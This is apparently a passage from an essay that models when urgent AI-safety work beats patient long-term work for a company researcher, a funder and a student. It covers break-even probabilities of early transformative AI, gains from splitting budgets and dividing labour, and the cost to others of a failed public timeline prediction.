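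The researcher's verdict depends on two assumptions. The first is that the company acts on safety findings. If it mostly ignores them, and urgent work is worth 1.5 instead of 4 when AI is early, the researcher needs a 33% to 62% chance of early arrival. A participant in the discussion of Ord's essay thought that people at AI companies have no power to make AI go well. If so, urgent safety work there would do no more good than patient work, and the wager would fail however likely early arrival is. The second assumption is that a faster race does harm only if AI comes late. If it does as much harm when AI comes early, the race harm that the researcher can tolerate at a 50% chance of early arrival falls from 3.1 to about 1.6, which is still well above the range.

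For the funder, a 50% chance of early AI is close to the borderline, so the decision depends on which grants it chooses. A funder who avoids campaigns tied to a date, and doesn't invest in the leading companies, removes almost all of the direct harm. Urgent grants are then worth making if the chance of early AI is above about 40%. The other important assumption is how much urgent money can buy. In Anthropic's experiment with automated researchers, the AI agents cost far less per hour than the human researchers. If work of that kind could absorb a large budget by 2027, urgent grants might be worth 3 units when AI is early, and the threshold would fall to between 19% and 38%. MacAskill and Taylor expect that opportunity mainly on longer timelines, so their advice to funders would be weaker if the opportunity came early.

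If the chance of early AI is 50%, the student should usually keep studying, unless the harm is below 0.2. At 67%, urgent work is better, except when the harm is at the very top of its range, where the two plans tie. A good job offer changes these thresholds most. If the student could do 2.5 units of good when AI is early, the threshold falls to between 23% and 41%. The student weighing a policy degree in Multiplier's *Timelines to what?* also has a good job available straight away, which is why modest extra leverage was enough to favour the job. Recovering well from burnout has a smaller effect. If that limits the harm from burnout to 0.3, the upper threshold drops from 67% to 58%.

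### Splitting the work

If every hour spent on a plan is worth the same, none of these three people gains by splitting their time between the two plans. Half a year on each is worth exactly the average of a full year on one and a full year on the other, so it is never worth more than a full year on the better plan. Splitting makes sense when the first hours spent on a plan are worth more than later ones.

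The first part of a budget often does more good than the rest. Suppose a funder spends the first fifth of its budget on urgent projects that already have staff and a plan, and this does 4 units of good per unit spent if AI is early, while spending the rest on urgent projects would do much less. At Ord's 20% chance, the first fifth has a break-even harm of about 0.28, although urgent grants as a whole lose at those odds. A funder who shares Ord's forecast would then make some urgent grants, choosing ones with little risk of harm, and spend the rest on projects that take longer.

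Dividing the work between people brings a larger gain. For every unit of good that urgent work adds if AI arrives early, the researcher gives up 0.14 to 0.46 units if it arrives late, counting direct harm. The funder gives up 0.6 to 1.5 units, and the student 0.9 to 2. The field therefore loses least when people already at the companies do the urgent work, and it should turn to students last. This supports Delaney's view that people should specialise even when they agree about the odds.

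Participants in an older discussion of timelines argued that teams at companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI would work on short-term agendas whatever a newcomer believed, so someone who wants to prepare for a late arrival will find better colleagues elsewhere. They also argued that if everybody left to do a doctorate, the field would produce less research now, and mainstream machine-learning researchers would have less to engage with. Another reader asked what people should do if they don't work at an AI company and don't expect to join one soon. On the student's figures, they should mostly prepare for later dates, even if they think early arrival has about a 50% chance.

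A division of labour works only if the people preparing for early arrival don't damage the work of those preparing for a late one. Suppose the researcher, besides testing models, publicly promises transformative AI by 2028. If it doesn't come, the researcher's own late payoff falls by at most 0.1. But for the student, who finishes a doctorate in 2033 and looks for officials willing to listen, patient work might be worth 0.7 instead of 1. Every student who had prepared for late arrival would bear the same loss, and the researcher's row in the table doesn't include these losses.
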